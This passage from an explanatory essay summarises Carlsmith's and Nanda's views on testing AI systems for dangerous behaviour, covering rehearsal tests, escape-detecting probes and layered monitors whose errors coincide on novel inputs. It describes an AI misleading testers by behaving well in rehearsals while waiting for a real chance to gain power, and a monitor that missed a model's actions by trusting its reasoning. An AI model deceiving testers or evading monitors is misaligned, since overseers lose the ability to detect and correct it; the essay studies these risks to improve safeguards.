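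The button matters because the temptation to use it is always there, as the temptation to gain power might be for an advanced AI. Carlsmith also assumes that the AI is not deliberately misleading its testers. If it were, it could leave the button alone during every rehearsal and wait for a real chance to use it.

The rehearsals are persuasive mainly because the groups of fans are so alike. Three successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, since a method that fails that often would still pass all three about 5% of the time. People are more confident about the Dolphins than three successes alone would justify because they know a fan's team has nothing to do with the button. Dangerous inputs may differ from every rehearsal in a way that does affect whether the method works.

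A rehearsal is therefore more informative if it includes whatever is likely to make the real step different. Carlsmith mentions three such changes: gaining power, getting new options and reflecting on one's values in new ways. Developers can study mild versions of each. To test a label such as "planning to escape", they could train the probe without any examples involving new permissions, then give the AI a few real but harmless permissions that it could misuse. They should write down beforehand what they expect the probe to do, and need an independent way of finding out what the AI was planning. A series of increasingly large changes would be better than a single one, because it could show whether the label gets worse gradually or fails all at once.

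When an AI is tested on new inputs, good behaviour should count as evidence as well as bad. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often treat an AI's strange behaviour on new inputs as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easier.

Carlsmith also considers altering the AI's internal beliefs so that it takes a harmless test for a real opportunity. This could remove the need for a convincing fake. But developers would have to find the pattern that represents "this is real" and know that it still represents this in a situation the AI has never met, so the method would depend on another concept label. Carlsmith doubts that developers can count on fake opportunities, and thinks that relying on an AI in some untested situations may be unavoidable.

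### Combining methods that can fail

In 2025 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in a personal capacity that, with current research methods, neither interpretability nor tests of outward behaviour are likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. Nanda's rough idea of "highly reliable" is a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Nanda used to think interpretability was a realistic route to such safeguards.

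This is partly because interpretability tools make errors, and nobody has a correct account of a model's workings to check their results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special rules alongside the parts researchers can understand. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the understandable part, but is not sure. Above all, it is much easier to find evidence of deception than to prove there is none, because researchers would have to know how much of the model they had missed.

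Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one layer among several. Probes take little enough compute to run on everything, and they can trigger a slower check, such as another model that reads the written reasoning. A method no more accurate than the others can still help if it makes different mistakes. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous inputs will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, and 10% if they miss the same inputs.

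Novel inputs can make the mistakes coincide. Suppose that 90% of dangerous inputs are of familiar kinds, on which each check misses 1%, and the other 10% are novel, on which each misses 91%. Each check then misses 10% overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, the share that both miss is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 8.3%

A developer who measured the two checks on familiar inputs alone would expect them to miss only one dangerous input in 10,000.

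One of Anthropic's monitors similarly missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's own reasoning. A new layer therefore helps most when it does not depend on the same information or assumptions as the old ones.

Nanda is unsure how far the pessimism extends. Large numbers of AI researchers might find better methods before anyone builds superintelligence, and imperfect safeguards could be valuable for the less capable systems that come first. Nanda also expects interpretability to be useful for investigating strange behaviour, because it can suggest explanations that people check in other ways. Anthropic's "strategic manipulation" feature was useful in this way because reviewers could read the episode it flagged, whether or not "manipulation" was the right word.
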